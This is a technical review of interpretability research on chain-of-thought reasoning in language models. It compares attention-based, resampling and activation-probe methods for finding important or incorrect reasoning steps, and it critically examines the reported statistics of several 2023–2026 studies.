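| Heads switched off | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 256 of 1,920 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 of 1,920 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

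With 128 heads turned off, accuracy did not differ significantly from normal in either condition. With 512 turned off, the gap of about 10 percentage points between the conditions was statistically significant ($p = 0.02$), so receiver heads seem to matter more than typical heads. But the gap became clear only when the experiment removed over a quarter of the model's heads, and removing that many ordinary heads also lowered accuracy by 27 points. The result also doesn't show that receiver heads help by bringing information from important sentences, because turning off a head removes everything it does.

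It is also unclear whether reasoning training creates receiver heads. When the team fed the same chains to a Qwen reasoning model and to the version from before reasoning training, the most attended sentences got up to 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters showed no such difference. *Thought Anchors in Reasoning vs Non-Reasoning Models* (2026) found receiver heads mostly in the late layers of a reasoning version of Qwen3 and in the early layers of Gemma 3, an ordinary chat model. But those models come from different families, and the comparison didn't match the lengths of their chains.

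### Blocking attention to a step

The third method in *Thought Anchors* keeps the text of the chain fixed but stops all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every head and layer. It then uses KL divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change at each later token, and averages the logarithm of that change over each later sentence. Doing this for each sentence shows which sentences depend directly on which others.

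In the base-16 problem, the map links sentence 12, which proposes checking the figure of 20, to sentence 43, which gives the new result as 19. It also links sentence 12 to sentence 66, which explains that leading zeros don't count, and sentence 32, the first to reach 419,430, to sentence 59, which confirms that number after a recheck. These links make sense to a reader, and many of the same sentences also receive high attention in the receiver heads.

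The correlation between the effects of suppression and those of resampling is 0.20 across all 20 chains, and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five places apart. Bogdan and colleagues regard this as substantial, since the methods measure partly different things. Resampling captures a sentence's total effect, including everything the model later writes because of it, while suppression captures only the direct effect on text that already exists. Resampling is also noisy, and suppression puts the model in a state that never occurred in training.

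Repetition probably lowers the correlation further. In the base-16 chain, sentence 33 repeats the 419,430 from sentence 32, so a model that can't attend to sentence 32 can still get the number from sentence 33. Suppressing attention to sentence 32 would then make that sentence look less important than the number it contains.

Shared wording can make two sentences appear logically connected when they aren't. In the legal project, JeaniceK and colleagues deleted sentences instead of masking them, and found that deleting one strongly affected a sentence 16 places later. Both sentences contain "The prosecution says" and "the threshold", so the effect may come from attention heads that copy repeated phrases rather than from reasoning.

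Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared several methods for ranking earlier reasoning steps by their influence on a later one, using chains from four reasoning models. They deleted the top-ranked steps, up to a fifth of the total, and measured how much less probable the later step became. A good ranking makes the probability fall quickly. On grade-school mathematics, their own method, which scores a step by deleting it, did 3–19% better than the masking method from *Thought Anchors*, which is unsurprising because the test also works by deletion.

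Another method used less compute but did much worse. It set the attention to a step to zero in only one layer and used a small network to estimate the effect on the output. Its scores were between about a third and three-fifths of those for masking. Zeroing attention in one layer leaves open most of the routes by which a step can affect later text.

### Why do some heads score 95%?

*ATTNPO* (Nie, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger results for attention. Nie and colleagues wanted to train reasoning models to write fewer unnecessary words, so they needed a way to tell essential steps from redundant ones that took little compute. A reasoning model usually writes a short, clean solution after its chain of thought. Nie and colleagues suspected that some attention heads focus on the essential steps while the model writes this solution, and they called them key-focus heads.

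They divided each chain at phrases such as "Wait", "First" and "Therefore", so a step can be longer than a sentence. For a given head, the score of step $s$ is

$$\mathcal{S}(s) = \frac{1}{|s|} \sum_{m \in \mathcal{F}} \sum_{n \in s} a_{mn},$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of tokens in the final solution, $|s|$ is the number of tokens in the step, and $a_{mn}$ is the attention weight from token $m$ to token $n$. If $E$ is the set of essential steps in a chain and $R$ the set of redundant ones, the head's step ranking accuracy (SRA) is

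$$\mathrm{SRA} = \frac{\big|\{(s^+, s^-) : s^+ \in E,\; s^- \in R,\; \mathcal{S}(s^+) > \mathcal{S}(s^-)\}\big|}{|E|\,|R|}.$$

This share of correctly ordered pairs is in effect an AUROC, computed within each chain and averaged over chains. The best head ordered 95% of pairs correctly in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 96% in one with 7 billion, but most heads were at chance or below.

A figure of 95% and a correlation of 0.22 look contradictory, but the two studies measured very different things.

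| | Receiver heads | Key-focus heads |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Solved 25–75% of the time | Solved at least 7 times in 8 on average |
| Chains | Half with wrong answers | All with right answers |
| Source of the attention | Later sentences of the chain | The final solution |
| Compared with | Effect of replacing the sentence | Labels from three language models |
| Unclear cases | Included | Left out |
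| Pairs in the right order | About 57%, by conversion | 95–96% |

The labels probably make the biggest difference. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro read each chain and marked its steps as essential or redundant, and Nie and colleagues kept only the steps on which all three agreed. The 95% therefore measures agreement with these models on the clearest cases, not how much the answer would change if a step were removed.

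It also matters which text the attention comes from. A final solution repeats the essential steps more tidily, so heads that copy text will attend to those steps in the chain. A reader could find much the same steps by comparing the solution with the chain. On easy problems, the redundant steps are often rechecks of an answer the model already has, and many begin with "Wait". Nie and colleagues deliberately chose easy problems because on hard ones even an apparently useless detour may have helped. They also picked the best of several hundred heads using the same problems on which they report its accuracy, which would raise the reported accuracy a little.

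*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result for stories about what different characters believe. Three PhD students marked the sentences that determine the answer to each question. In 89 of 100 cases, all the marked sentences were among the three that the model's last layer attended to most. This result also compares attention with readers' judgments, and it concerns sentences in the story, not steps in the model's reasoning.

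In one test, Nie and colleagues took reasoning chains that had reached right answers on AIME 2024, a difficult math competition, and removed either the 30% of steps with the highest scores or the 30% with the lowest. The model then had to write its solution from the remaining steps. Removing low-scoring steps made little difference, while removing high-scoring ones lowered its results. So the scores give some indication of which steps the solution needs, even on hard problems. But a high-scoring step might simply state the answer, and removing it would lower the results even if the rest of the reasoning contributed nothing.

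The training results are consistent with attention scores being a useful but limited signal. When training used attention scores to choose which steps to discourage, the smaller model became 7.3 percentage points more accurate on six sets of mathematics problems and wrote about 60% less. A penalty on length alone gave slightly higher accuracy (62.2% against 61.8%), but using the attention scores cut length by a further 23%.

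### Attention to single tokens

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, looked at individual tokens instead of sentences. They sorted the heads of Qwen3-4B-Base by how far back each one looks on average. Heads with the shortest reach they called local, and heads with the longest reach global. From the average weights in each group, $\bar{a}^{\text{loc}}$ and $\bar{a}^{\text{glob}}$, they computed two scores:

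$$\mathrm{WAAD}_i = \sum_{j \le i} \bar{a}^{\text{loc}}_{ij}\, \min(i-j,\, W), \qquad \mathrm{FAI}_j = \frac{1}{|T(j)|}\sum_{i \in T(j)} \bar{a}^{\text{glob}}_{ij}.$$

WAAD (windowed average attention distance) measures how far back the local heads attend from token $i$ on average, with distances capped at $W$, which was 10 tokens in the training runs. FAI (future attention influence) is the average attention that token $j$ receives from the global heads at later tokens $T(j)$, which are 10 to 100 positions after $j$.

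In a stock phrase such as "by the way", local heads attend only to the previous word or two. At the start of a new phrase they attend further back, and the model's next-token prediction is also less certain. Tokens with high FAI, which later tokens attend to heavily, tend to be definitions, intermediate results or decisions. Li and colleagues describe a rhythm in which the model attends further back to prepare a new phrase, then writes an "anchor" token that later text keeps attending to. This is only a tendency, since a peak in FAI coincided with or followed a peak in WAAD (how far back the local heads attend) 53% of the time, compared with 37% for randomly shuffled positions. The global heads agree better with receiver heads, as their FAI peaks coincided 61% of the time, compared with 22% by chance.

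To test whether the anchors influence what follows, the researchers replaced the token at a high-FAI or low-FAI position with another of the model's likely tokens, then let the model continue. For 70 mathematics problems, they measured the word overlap between the new and original continuations. The overlap averaged 0.53 after high-FAI changes and 0.63 after low-FAI changes. The high-FAI change altered the continuation more in 87% of trials.

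The direction is therefore consistent, but the difference in overlap is only 0.10. The measure also counts words, and a solution can reach the same answer in different words. Anchors are also often numbers or key terms. Changing "36" to "40" alters the content of the reasoning in a way that changing "so" to "then" doesn't, so some of the effect could come from the kind of token rather than the attention it gets.

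Li and colleagues then gave these tokens more weight in training. Accuracy on a number puzzle was 63.1%, compared with 52.6% after ordinary training and 55.0% when random tokens got the extra weight. Gains on mathematics averaged 2 to 4 percentage points. Giving extra weight to the tokens with the lowest scores brought no improvement. These gains make it more likely that attention marks useful places in the text, but a token can be useful for training even if a particular answer doesn't depend on it.

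### Do activations identify important steps better?

A probe on activations can score a step as soon as the model has written it, while an attention score also requires the text that follows. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on five reasoning models, treating each sentence as a step.

They define a step's importance by whether it can be removed. The shortened chain must pass two tests. It must be sufficient, meaning that the model gives the right answer in at least four of five attempts after reading it. It must also be attainable, meaning that the model assigns it nearly as high a probability as the full chain. The second test rules out a chain that consists only of the answer, which would be sufficient, but which the model would not write straight after reading a hard problem. They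 also deleted any sentence that reveals the answer on its own.

The method removed sentences one by one, ordered by gradient-based estimates of their influence on later sentences, because a long chain has too many subsets to try them all. On HARP, a set of competition problems, this left 23–28% of the sentences, depending on the model. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose and ranked the sentences by reading them, 32–41% remained.

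Removing sentences in random order left 24–32%, which is better than Gemini's ranking and almost as good as the gradients. Across both problem sets and all five models, gradients beat random order in nine of ten comparisons, but only by about 2 to 4 percentage points. Apparently many different subsets of a chain are enough to reach the answer, so whether a sentence counts as important depends partly on which others have already been removed.

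The probes classified each sentence as important or removable using its activations from all layers, averaged over its tokens. They matched the labels from this procedure at least 80% of the time, where chance was 50%. Gemini, judging from the text, was right at most 60% of the time. When the model processed the sentence without the problem and the earlier steps, the probe's accuracy fell by 10–20 percentage points, so the signal depends on context as well as wording. A probe trained on one model's activations could also predict which steps were important for another model.

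The gap between 80% and 60% exaggerates the advantage of activations, since the probe had thousands of labelled examples to learn from and Gemini had none. Classifiers trained on the labels but given only the text scored in between. The labels also leave out the sentences that were hardest to classify, as in the *ATTNPO* study. They come from the model's gradients, which might favour a probe that reads the model's activations, so Nikankin and colleagues repeated the experiment with other labels.

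These results don't settle whether activations are a better guide than attention. Nikankin and colleagues did not include attention weights in their comparison, and their 80% can't be compared with the 95% for key-focus heads or the 0.22 for receiver heads, because each study defines importance differently. Activations have the practical advantage of being available before the model writes the later steps, while attention lets a researcher see which later sentences draw on a step. The probes don't show this, and when Nikankin and colleagues tried to interpret the probes' weights or sort the important steps by function, they found nothing clear.

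### An important step can be wrong

Even a perfect measure of importance would not show whether a step is correct. Suppose a problem has one right answer and one common wrong answer. A good sentence raises the probability of the right answer from 40% to 80%, and a bad one lowers it from 60% to 20%. Both have an importance of 0.38 under the resampling formula, because it doesn't take into account which answer is right.

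The studies of key-focus heads and activation probes don't test this question, because both kept only chains that ended in the right answer. Half of the chains in *Thought Anchors* ended in a wrong answer, and one of them shows how much influence a false step can have. The problem asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. In sentence 39, the model counts 48 fours in the units place, 50 in the tens and 89 in the hundreds, for a total of 187. But 49 of the page numbers end in 4, so the total should be 188. In sentence 63, the model subtracts 98 eights from 187 and gets 89, when the correct difference is 90.

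Resampling showed that both of these false sentences affected what the model wrote next. Sentence 39 made a later recheck of the hundreds place 22 percentage points less likely. Sentence 63 made six later sentences that question or check the result more likely, by 16 to 28 points each. The model rechecked its count several times but still reached a wrong answer.

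## Do attention patterns differ when reasoning fails or goes unread?

Attention patterns might show that something has gone wrong with a model's reasoning, though they can't show whether a particular step is true. A model may distribute its attention differently in chains of thought that end in a wrong answer. Or it may attend to a chain in much the same way whatever the sentences say, which would suggest that it isn't using their content.

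### Recovering a proof from attention

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, studied models that wrote no steps and answered with a single token. Each problem listed several statements, and usually only some of them mattered. The correct derivation forms a tree, with its starting facts at the bottom and the rules it applies higher up. Hou and colleagues tried to recover this tree from the models' attention.

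For each statement, they recorded how much attention it received in each layer, averaged over heads. A simple classifier compared these numbers with those of labelled examples. It guessed which statements the derivation uses, and then the level of the tree at which each useful statement belongs. If $F$ is the classifier's F1 score and $F_{\text{rand}}$ its score on an untrained model with random weights, the recovery score is

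$$S = \frac{F - F_{\text{rand}}}{1 - F_{\text{rand}}}.$$

A score of 0 means that attention is no more informative than in the untrained model, and 1 means perfect recovery.

GPT-2 had to find, for example, the third-smallest of 16 numbers. Training on the task raised its accuracy from zero to at least 91%, and the scores for picking out the relevant numbers rose from between 0.06 and 0.26 to between 0.77 and 0.94. In the trained model, switching off the 10% of attention heads most selective about a number's size greatly reduced accuracy, while switching off the 40% most selective about its position made little difference.

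LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, judged whether a conclusion was true or false in short logic puzzles from a dataset called ProofWriter. These are its results on puzzles whose tree has two levels:

| Statements in the puzzle | Accuracy | Score for finding useful statements | Score for placing them in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 0.45 | 0.93 |
| 12 | 91% | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| 24 | 86% | 0.09 | 0.80 |

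With 24 statements, LLaMA's attention barely distinguished the useful statements from the others, yet the model was usually right. So a missing attention pattern doesn't imply failed reasoning. (Averaging over heads may also have hidden a few heads that did pick out the useful statements.)

Hou and colleagues compared the scores with accuracy in 2,048 random samples of 64 to 128 puzzles each. Across the samples, accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with the score for placing statements in the tree, but only 0.27 with the score for finding them. The 0.71 correlation is for groups of puzzles, so it doesn't measure how well attention would predict whether a single answer is correct. Puzzles with more irrelevant statements are also harder and tend to have lower scores, so differences in the mix of puzzles could produce part of the correlation.

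### Comparing a model that succeeds with one that fails

Hsiao and Dutta (2025), in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, compared two different models on one short proof, whereas Hou and colleagues compared GPT-2 before and after training. The prompt contains the facts "Sterpuses are transparent" and "Wren is a sterpus" and a request to prove that Wren is transparent. Google's gemma-2-9b-it completes the last line, "Wren is", with "transparent", while GPT-2 completes it with "a sterpus", which only repeats a premise.

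In the first head of the last layer, Gemma attends more to adjectives such as "loud" and "transparent", while GPT-2 attends more to words such as "Every" and "is". Hsiao and Dutta infer that models that can reason correctly attend more to the next correct token and to words of the right grammatical type.

One proof is very little evidence for this, and the models differ in much more than whether they got the proof right. Gemma has about 79 times as many parameters as GPT-2, 42 layers instead of 12, different training data, and further training to follow instructions. Any of these differences could change what the first head of the last layer does, and there is no reason to expect that head to serve the same function in both models.

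Comparing other heads suggests a simpler explanation. In 13 of Gemma's 16 heads, "transparent" received more attention than any other token except the first. In four of GPT-2's heads, the same was true of "ster", the start of the wrong word GPT-2 was about to write. So both models have heads that attend to the word they are about to copy, whether or not it is correct.

Hsiao and Dutta also fine-tuned GPT-2 on proofs of this kind, which raised its accuracy above 90%. Comparing attention maps from before and after that training would have been better, because the size and architecture, at least, would have been the same.

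### Step-Saliency

*Reasoning Fails Where Step Flow Breaks* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, ACL 2026) compares correct and incorrect reasoning chains that the same model wrote for the same prompt, which keeps model size and problem difficulty constant.

Their method, Step-Saliency, combines each attention weight with a gradient. The text consists of the question, the steps of the chain of thought and a summary, the short solution at the end. A step here is usually a sentence or a line. For one layer with $H$ heads, the influence of token $j$ on token $i$, and of segment $A$ on segment $B$, are

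$$I_{ij} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left|a^{(h)}_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_i}{\partial a^{(h)}_{ij}}\right|, \qquad M_{B\leftarrow A} = \frac{1}{|A|\,|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\sum_{j\in A}\frac{I_{ij}}{\sum_{m\le i} I_{im}} .$$

Here $a^{(h)}_{ij}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, and $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the negative log-probability of the token the model wrote at that point. The derivative measures how strongly that probability responds to the weight. It depends on the value vector at token $j$, so an attention sink with a tiny value vector scores low despite its large weight. The second formula divides each token's scores by their sum and averages them over every pair of tokens in the two segments. This gives a small table showing how much each step draws on each earlier one.

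In the shallow layers (the first quarter), correct chains keep a visible link to the question and several earlier steps, while in wrong chains the influence is concentrated on the current step and its neighbours. Xu and colleagues call this Shallow Lock-in. In the deep layers (the last quarter), the chain's influence fades in both groups, but faster in wrong chains. The summary then draws mostly on itself and the last few steps. They call this Deep Decay. They found both patterns in three open reasoning models (GPT-OSS-20B, R1-Distill-32B and QwQ-32B-Preview).

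Xu and colleagues write that the patterns "reliably separate" wrong chains from correct ones, but their evidence is average curves for each group. They don't report an AUROC or any other measure of how often the map would identify a wrong chain. Each chain is labeled by whether its final answer is correct, so the maps don't show which step contains the error.

The averaging could also create a misleading difference. If a step of 10 tokens gets 40% of its influence from itself, its self-influence score is 0.04. A 20-token step with the same 40% has a score of 0.02. Wrong chains would therefore appear more locked-in if their steps were shorter, and Xu and colleagues don't report matching the chains for step length.

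### Does changing the pattern prevent errors?

Xu and colleagues then tried to correct the two patterns while the model was writing, using an intervention called StepFlow. In the shallow layers, StepFlow guarantees the question a minimum share of each head's attention, up to 15%, while the model writes the chain. Suppose a head gives 5% to the question, 90% to the chain so far and 5% to other tokens. StepFlow adds $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$ to the attention scores of the question tokens and $\ln(0.80/0.90) \approx -0.12$ to those of the chain, which changes the shares to 15%, 80% and 5%. While the model writes the summary, StepFlow guarantees the minimum share to the chain instead.

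In the deep layers, StepFlow averages the value vectors of the step that just ended, multiplies the average by 0.06 and adds the result to the residual stream at the first token of the next step. Neither change involves retraining.

The table shows percent accuracy before and after the intervention. AIME and MATH-500 contain competition mathematics, GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

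| Model | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B | 39.2 → 43.8 | 92.8 → 93.8 | 49.1 → 57.6 | 37.6 → 47.1 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 50.2 → 57.7 | 93.9 → 94.2 | 59.1 → 63.1 | 53.1 → 59.9 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 54.9 → 66.7 | 94.3 → 95.6 | 62.1 → 64.5 | 57.2 → 63.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 62.0 → 69.2 | 89.2 → 90.5 | 65.2 → 70.3 | 70.0 → 79.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 40.0 → 48.0 | 90.6 → 92.0 | 58.1 → 63.3 | 41.4 → 50.3 |

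Accuracy rose in all 36 comparisons, including those with AIME 2024, the AMC 2023 competition and GPT-OSS-20B at low effort. The average gain was 5.4 percentage points. Computing time also rose by about a third. But a prompt telling the models to make a plan and check their intermediate results raised accuracy by an average of 3.0 points, so a good part of the gain is available without intervening on the model's internals.

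One of the corrected errors, in which a model fails to use part of a correct step, shows the kind of failure that Xu and colleagues describe. Working on an AIME problem, the model correctly derives two expressions, $300\cos\theta - 468\sin\theta$ and $24\cos\theta + 36\sin\theta$, but it leaves out the $36\sin\theta$ when it adds them and eventually answers 593. With StepFlow, it gets $324\cos\theta - 432\sin\theta$, whose maximum is the correct answer, 540.

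Xu and colleagues credit this correction to the change in the shallow layers, but that explanation doesn't fit their own definition. While the model writes the chain, the shallow change moves attention from the whole chain to the question, so the earlier derivation gets less attention, too. The change in the deep layers is a more plausible cause, because it carries the previous step forward. (Their other worked example is confusing. The corrected chain calculates 0.833 but chooses the option for 0.75, which the paper marks as right.)

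The evidence that the step structure matters is stronger. When Xu and colleagues placed the step boundaries at random, GPT-OSS-20B's score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 70.3% to 66.8%. That is almost the same as the 66.7% it reached with only the shallow change, which doesn't use those boundaries. So the deep change seems to help only when it carries over a real step.

It is less clear that StepFlow specifically repairs lost information. Xu and colleagues classified the AIME errors it corrected and found that 72% involved a forgotten premise or an intermediate result that the model failed to carry forward, while 10–14% were conceptual. But they don't report how common each type was among all the original errors. If 72% of those also involved lost information, an intervention that corrected errors at random would give the same figure. They acknowledge that the evidence for a causal link between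 the diagnosed patterns and the improvement is only suggestive.

Information can flow well and still spread a mistake. In one AIME problem, the model drops an absolute value in its third step, and StepFlow makes it carry the resulting wrong constraint forward more reliably.

Another intervention had smaller effects on logic problems. In *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) used prompts that give each rule a label, such as "Rule14", so that the chain of thought can refer to it. They found three kinds of attention head in the last layer of Qwen3-8B. Anchor heads attend mostly from a word to itself, copy heads reproduce whole phrases such as "Gary is round", and aggregation heads spread a new conclusion to many later tokens.

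Nguyen and colleagues suspected that models lose track of a rule's content when the chain mentions only its label. They therefore changed the anchor and copy heads, only while the model processed the prompt, so that each label attended more to the words of its own rule and not at all to those of other rules. With Qwen3-32B, accuracy on ProofWriter rose from 79.7% to 82.5%. Across three models, two prompt styles and up to five datasets, accuracy rose in 23 of 27 comparisons, and the average gain over all 27 was about one percentage point.

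A gain of 1.5 points on FOLIO, a set of 204 expert-written logic problems, is only three more correct answers. The 32B models also improved when Nguyen and colleagues changed all the heads, so it isn't clear that the anchor and copy heads have a special role. On ProofWriter, Phi-4 gained only one point with one style of prompt and didn't improve with the other. Nguyen and colleagues say that many of the remaining errors come from choosing the wrong rule or from mismatching the question and the derived facts at the end.

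### Does the model attend to what a step says or where it stands?

A model can attend heavily to a chain of thought simply because it lies between the question and the answer. In *The illusion of reasoning*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tried to separate the effect of position from attention to the content by shuffling the chain's sentences.

Most of their study concerns behaviour. They remove one sentence at a time and ask the model to answer from the rest. Step necessity is the share of removals that change the answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Kimi-K2.5 gets 2% right without a chain of thought and 96% with one, but its step necessity is only 1%, so it needs a chain but almost never any particular sentence. On the same problems, step necessity is 4% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 91% for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

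For the attention test, Basu and Chakraborty used three smaller open models and 50 examples per task. They measured the share of the final token's attention that goes to the reasoning chain in each layer, and how far that share drops from the early layers to the late ones. They repeated the measurement after shuffling the chain's sentences. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the DeepSeek model's attention to the chain dropped by 13% with the original order and by 1% with the shuffled one, a gap of 12 points. If attention depended only on position, the gap should be about zero.

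| Task | DeepSeek-R1 (7B distilled) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Common-sense questions | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| School science (ARC) | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 19 | 11 | 3 |
| Medical questions | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Across all five tasks, the gap averages about 10 points for both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B, so the table gives little support for Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that reasoning training makes a model process the content of its steps more deeply. They report gaps of 7–19 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7–15 for Qwen3-8B, but those ranges leave out the medical questions. The difference between these two models and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B is clearer.

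Shuffling also doesn't isolate content very well, because it keeps every sentence and changes only the order. Order matters much more in a calculation than in a list of remarks about a film review, yet DeepSeek's gap is smaller for maths (7 points) than for reviews (19 points). This may be because the last sentence of a chain often states the answer, and shuffling moves it away from the end. That could change the attention pattern even if the model ignores the other steps.

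The size of the drop is also hard to interpret. In another version of the paper, Basu and Chakraborty treat a larger drop in attention to the original chain as a sign that the model doesn't need its steps. But in the shuffling test, a larger drop for the original chain than for the shuffled one counts as evidence that the model reads the steps.

On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B has a gap of 7 points, but removing a step changed its answer only 5% of the time, so it seems to attend to the content of steps that its answer doesn't depend on. Qwen3-0.6B has no gap, but removing a step changed its answer 55% of the time, so it needs its steps but seems to attend only to their position. Taken at face value, these results mean that the gap and step necessity can't substitute for each other.

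There are less surprising explanations, however. The larger model may use a step when it is present and recompute it when it is missing, as in the pen problem. The smaller model may change its answer because the gap in the text disrupts its processing, or because it copies a number from whichever sentence now comes last.

Measurements of step necessity can also be badly wrong for technical reasons. Basu and Chakraborty first calculated a step necessity of 73% for Claude Opus on news classification, then found that their software was misreading the model's answers and corrected the figure to 3.5%. They don't describe a control that asks for the answer again with every step in place, which would show how often the answer changes anyway.

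The samples are also small, and the attention gaps have no error margins. The DeepSeek models with a step necessity above 90% have 32 and 70 billion parameters, but the attention test used a different DeepSeek model. Attention and step necessity can therefore be compared directly only in the two Qwen models, one of which is about 13 times as large as the other.

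## Can activations show that an intermediate step is wrong?

Comparing attention in right and wrong chains of thought shows how the two groups differ on average, but not whether a particular step is correct. A probe trained to recognise correct steps predicts this for each step.

### How to build a correctness probe

Researchers collect chains of thought and label parts of them as correct or incorrect. The labelled unit may be a single step, an answer the model reaches partway through, or the final answer. They then run the text through the model and record one activation $h$ per unit at a chosen layer, usually at the unit's last token, where attention can bring in information from the whole unit. The probe uses $h$ to compute the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)})$ that the unit is correct.

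Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to make the following loss small over $N$ examples, where $y_i$ is 1 for a correct unit and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\big].$$

A wrong step adds 0.69 to the total log loss if the probe gives it a 0.5 probability of being correct, and 4.6 if the probe gives it a probability of 0.99, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most.

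The test problems must not appear in the probe's training data. Steps from the same problem share numbers and wording, so a probe trained on some of them could do well on the rest just by detecting which problem they come from.

AUROC measures how well the probe ranks steps, but not whether its probabilities are accurate. For that, researchers check its calibration: of the steps that get a probability near 0.9, about 90% should be correct. They sort the steps into bins by probability and compute the expected calibration error,

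$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{N_k}{N}\,\big|\,\text{share correct in bin } k - \text{average probability in bin } k\,\big| ,$$

where $N_k$ is the number of steps in bin $k$. Suppose a probe gives 60 steps a probability of 0.9, and 51 of them (85%) are correct. It gives another 40 steps a probability of 0.3, and 16 of them (40%) are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07.

Good calibration alone doesn't make a useful detector. If 77% of steps are correct, a probe that outputs 0.77 for every step has a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 50%.

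### Probing the answers a model reaches along the way

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) probed six open reasoning models: QwQ-32B and five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which ranged from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic puzzles. They split each reasoning chain at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", then merged the pieces into chunks that each contain an attempted answer to the whole problem. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to check each attempt against the true answer, and trained probes to predict whether the attempt was correct from the last layer's activation at the chunk's last token. They also tried probes with a hidden layer, but 15 of the 24 probes they selected were linear.

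The chunks average about 270 to 1,800 tokens, depending on the model and dataset. The probe therefore scores an answer rather than each line that led to it, so a reader still has to find the mistake in a flagged chunk.

For the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, AUROC was 82% on GSM8K, 84% on MATH, 80% on AIME and 67% on the logic puzzles. Larger models generally gave better results. The best result was above 90%, for a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, but it was based on only 104 answers to 25 problems. Calibration errors across all models and datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.14, and most were below 0.1.

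The accuracy figures overstate how well the probes detect wrong answers, because most of the answers are correct. On MATH, the 8B model's probe was right about 80% of the time. Its precision and recall imply that around 70% of the answers were correct, and that the probe caught roughly 60% of the wrong answers while also flagging 12% of the correct ones. For QwQ-32B on GSM8K, the probe was 83% accurate but labeled nearly every answer correct, whether or not it was.

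Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe to predict whether the next answer would be correct before the model finished writing it. Accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, 69% at the halfway point and 74% near the end, compared with a peak of 79%. Calling every answer correct would be about as accurate as the probe was at the halfway point. AUROC, which doesn't reward that strategy, also rose as the model got closer to the answer.

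They then used the probe to stop the 8B model early on MATH problems, accepting the first intermediate answer whose probability of being correct exceeded a threshold. With a threshold of 0.85, the model wrote about 24% fewer tokens and accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for full chains. With a threshold of 0.9, it wrote 19% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was less accurate than using the probe, at about 82.5% compared with 87.4% for similar length.

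The saving from early exit may not carry over to harder problems. The test allowed at most 10,000 tokens per problem, but when Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) ran a distilled model on AIME 2025 in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, 56.7% of its reasoning chains exceeded that limit. They also note that MATH was public before developers trained these models, so the probe may partly detect memorised answers.

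### Choosing between candidate steps

In *Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and Hong (2025) tested whether activations can reveal errors in individual steps. They took the worked solutions from GSM8K and from StrategyQA, a set of common-sense questions, and had GPT-4o rewrite some of the steps to contain an error. This gave them 8,000 labelled training steps from GSM8K and 7,242 from StrategyQA, plus 1,000 from each for validation. They trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head (the vector it computes, not its attention weights), and the probes on the best heads classified up to 85% of the steps correctly.

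In this design, the right and wrong steps come from the same problems and follow the same earlier steps, so a probe can't separate them by difficulty or position. But GPT-4o wrote the wrong steps and the right ones came from the datasets, so the probe could be detecting who wrote the step. The probed model wrote neither, and its own mistakes may produce different activations. Chen and colleagues do show that a paraphrase of a correct answer, about how bears protect themselves in fights, barely changes the probes' output, while a false answer changes it a lot. However, this is a single example, and the answer isn't a step in a chain of thought.

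A better test is whether the probe helps a model reason. Chen and colleagues combined the best heads' outputs into one confidence score. At each step, the model proposed three candidates, and the program kept the one with the highest value of

$$\text{Score}(C) = \lambda\,\beta(C) + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{P}(C),$$

where $\beta(C)$ is the probe's confidence in candidate $C$, $\bar{P}(C)$ is the average probability the model gave to the candidate's tokens (a geometric mean), and $\lambda$ was 0.5. A candidate with a confidence of 0.9 and a token probability of 0.5 scores 0.70. It would beat a more fluent candidate with 0.4 and 0.8, which scores 0.60.

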